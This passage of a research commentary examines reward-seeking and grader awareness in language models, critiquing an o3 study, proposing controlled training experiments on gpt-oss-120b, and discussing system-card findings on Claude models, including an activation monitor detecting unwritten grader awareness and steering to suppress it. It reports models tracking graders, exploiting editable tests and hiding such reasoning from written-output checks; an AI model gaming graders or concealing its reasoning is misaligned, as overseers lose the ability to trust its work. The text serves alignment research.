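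The researchers also didn't compare runs with different rewards. They hypothesize that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking because tracking the grader helps a model earn reward in almost any environment. But the coding tasks in o3's training may have included many unit tests and scoring scripts, and long exposure to these might make a model more likely to think about graders, regardless of what was rewarded.

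Researchers could test this more cheaply on open models. They could train separate copies of gpt-oss-120b on the same coding tasks with tests the model can edit, tests it can't edit, or rewards shuffled among the answers to each problem, using several seeds for each condition. If the grader gap grew just as much with shuffled rewards, exposure to graders or the update rule would be enough to explain it. If it grew with both kinds of real test, ordinary success would be enough to produce reward-seeking, and fixing exploitable tests would not prevent it.

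### Grader awareness inside Claude models

Anthropic used a monitor that reads internal activations to look for grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8. According to the model's system card, a report on its testing that Højmark and colleagues discuss, the monitor found signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Counts of written metagaming would miss these cases.

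The system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit. Both this difference and the model's unwritten reasoning about graders grew during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same team's shorter account of its study, rightly treats these as findings about grader awareness rather than direct measurements of reward-seeking, since a model may know that it is being graded without trying to please the grader.

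Anthropic also tested the effect of this awareness by adjusting Fable 5's activations to suppress its representation of graders in training environments with a high risk of exploitation. The model then showed fewer of the habits that Anthropic believed the graders encouraged, and it earned less reward. This is a removal experiment like those on written reasoning, but it targets an internal representation. It comes closer than the grader gap to testing direct selection, because it measures whether grader awareness raises the reward.

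But the effects were mostly superficial, such as changes in style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour. Making the training environments look more like real use changed some of these stylistic habits considerably but reduced grader awareness only modestly at most, so something else must influence the habits too. Adjusting activations can also make a model perform worse in general. An equally strong adjustment in an unrelated direction would show how much of the lost reward came from this general damage. If the loss was specific to grader awareness, repeating the experiment on earlier checkpoints would show whether the awareness was already earning reward while it spread.
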